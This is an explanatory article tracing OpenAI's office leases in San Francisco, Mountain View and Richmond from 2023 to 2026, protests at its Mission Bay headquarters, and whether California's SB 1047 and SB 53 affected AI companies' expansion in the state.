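In 2023, Uber subleased two of the four buildings at its headquarters, 1455 and 1515 Third Street, to OpenAI. The deal was the city's largest lease since 2018, when Facebook took 755,900 square feet. The Real Deal's *OpenAI subleases two San Francisco buildings from Uber* (2023) credited the news to the Chronicle, and an Uber spokesperson confirmed the deal to Fortune. The negotiations took months, partly because the landlords had to consent.

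In September 2024 OpenAI took all 315,000 square feet of 550 Terry Francois Boulevard, the former headquarters of the clothing chain Old Navy. The Real Deal wrote that this brought the company's space to nearly a million square feet, but the two Mission Bay deals add up to only about 802,000. CoStar News (2024) called the deal a lease, while The Real Deal called it a sublease.

OpenAI passed one million square feet of San Francisco office space in March 2026, when it subleased about 280,000 square feet at 1800 Owens Street, Dropbox's former headquarters. According to *OpenAI surges past 1M sf of offices in SF* (Malone Méndez, 2026), the Chronicle reported the deal and cited a Newmark market report as confirmation. The sublease brought OpenAI's total to roughly 1.08 million square feet, all in Mission Bay. The Chronicle also credited OpenAI's presence with drawing other startups to the neighborhood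 because they want to be near its workers.

OpenAI was also growing elsewhere in the Bay Area. Early in 2026 it leased a five-building campus in Mountain View, in Silicon Valley. Bisnow's *OpenAI Leases 5-Building Mountain View Office Campus* puts the size at 450,000 square feet, while The Real Deal (2026) puts it at 439,000, with room for 1,800 to 2,200 workers. At the same density, the Mission Bay buildings would hold about 4,400 to 5,400, though capacity is a poor guide to daily attendance. OpenAI also leased 202,000 square feet on an industrial site in Richmond, across the bay.

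Neely described the move south as a reversal. Google, Apple and Facebook started in Silicon Valley, and technology companies of that era often expanded north later to attract young workers who preferred the city. OpenAI started in San Francisco and is now looking for large campuses in the suburbs. Some of the AI boom's jobs and housing demand will therefore go to other cities. In Mountain View, developers were already planning homes near the new campus.

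OpenAI's latest deal took it into San Francisco's Financial District, where in November 2026 it leased 115,000 square feet at 475 Sansome Street for its hardware venture with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture* (Maxwell, 2026) reported the lease, crediting the Chronicle. The lease brings OpenAI's offices in the city to about 1.2 million square feet. The venture had yet to sell anything, and according to a court filing, its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027.

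OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay has also become a place to protest the company's work. On 22 February 2025, members of the group Stop AI chained the front doors shut and police detained them, according to a photo caption in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Several were still awaiting trial that December. In March 2026, protesters calling themselves "QuitGPT" rallied there against the company's deal with the Pentagon, Local News Matters reported.

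### Would SB 1047 have driven companies away?

The timing of the Terry Francois deal helps test OpenAI's warning about SB 1047. The company was already close to an agreement in April 2024, two months after Wiener introduced the bill. CoStar News reported the final lease on 23 September, six days before Newsom vetoed the bill. OpenAI was evidently willing to commit to a large new office in San Francisco while the bill could still have become law.

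This doesn't prove the warning was wrong. OpenAI may have expected a veto, and it could have sublet the building if its plans changed. Its warning was also about engineers and entrepreneurs, and a founder who chose Austin over San Francisco would not show up in reporting on San Francisco leases. And if Wiener was right that the bill would still apply to companies that moved, OpenAI had little reason to leave, even if it disliked the rules.

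Even a wave of departures would have been hard to interpret. Zynga and Airbnb gave up most of their space near Mission Bay before Wiener wrote the bill, as the pandemic and hybrid work reduced the need for offices. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 and the companies had given up that space in 2025, opponents would probably have blamed the law.

The AI industry's growth since Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 is somewhat better evidence, because SB 53 is in force. OpenAI has since added about 395,000 square feet in San Francisco, and its new sites in Mountain View and Richmond are also in California. Anthropic has passed a million square feet. So a state law on AI safety did not, by itself, stop the largest developers from expanding in the state. But KQED described SB 53 in a headline as "tailored" to the industry's tastes, and the law leaves out the audits, shutdown requirement and liability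 that made companies fight SB 1047. Funding is also a more likely explanation for the growth than either bill. OpenAI announced a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, and with that much to spend, it would probably have rented more offices in the Bay Area even if Newsom had signed SB 1047.
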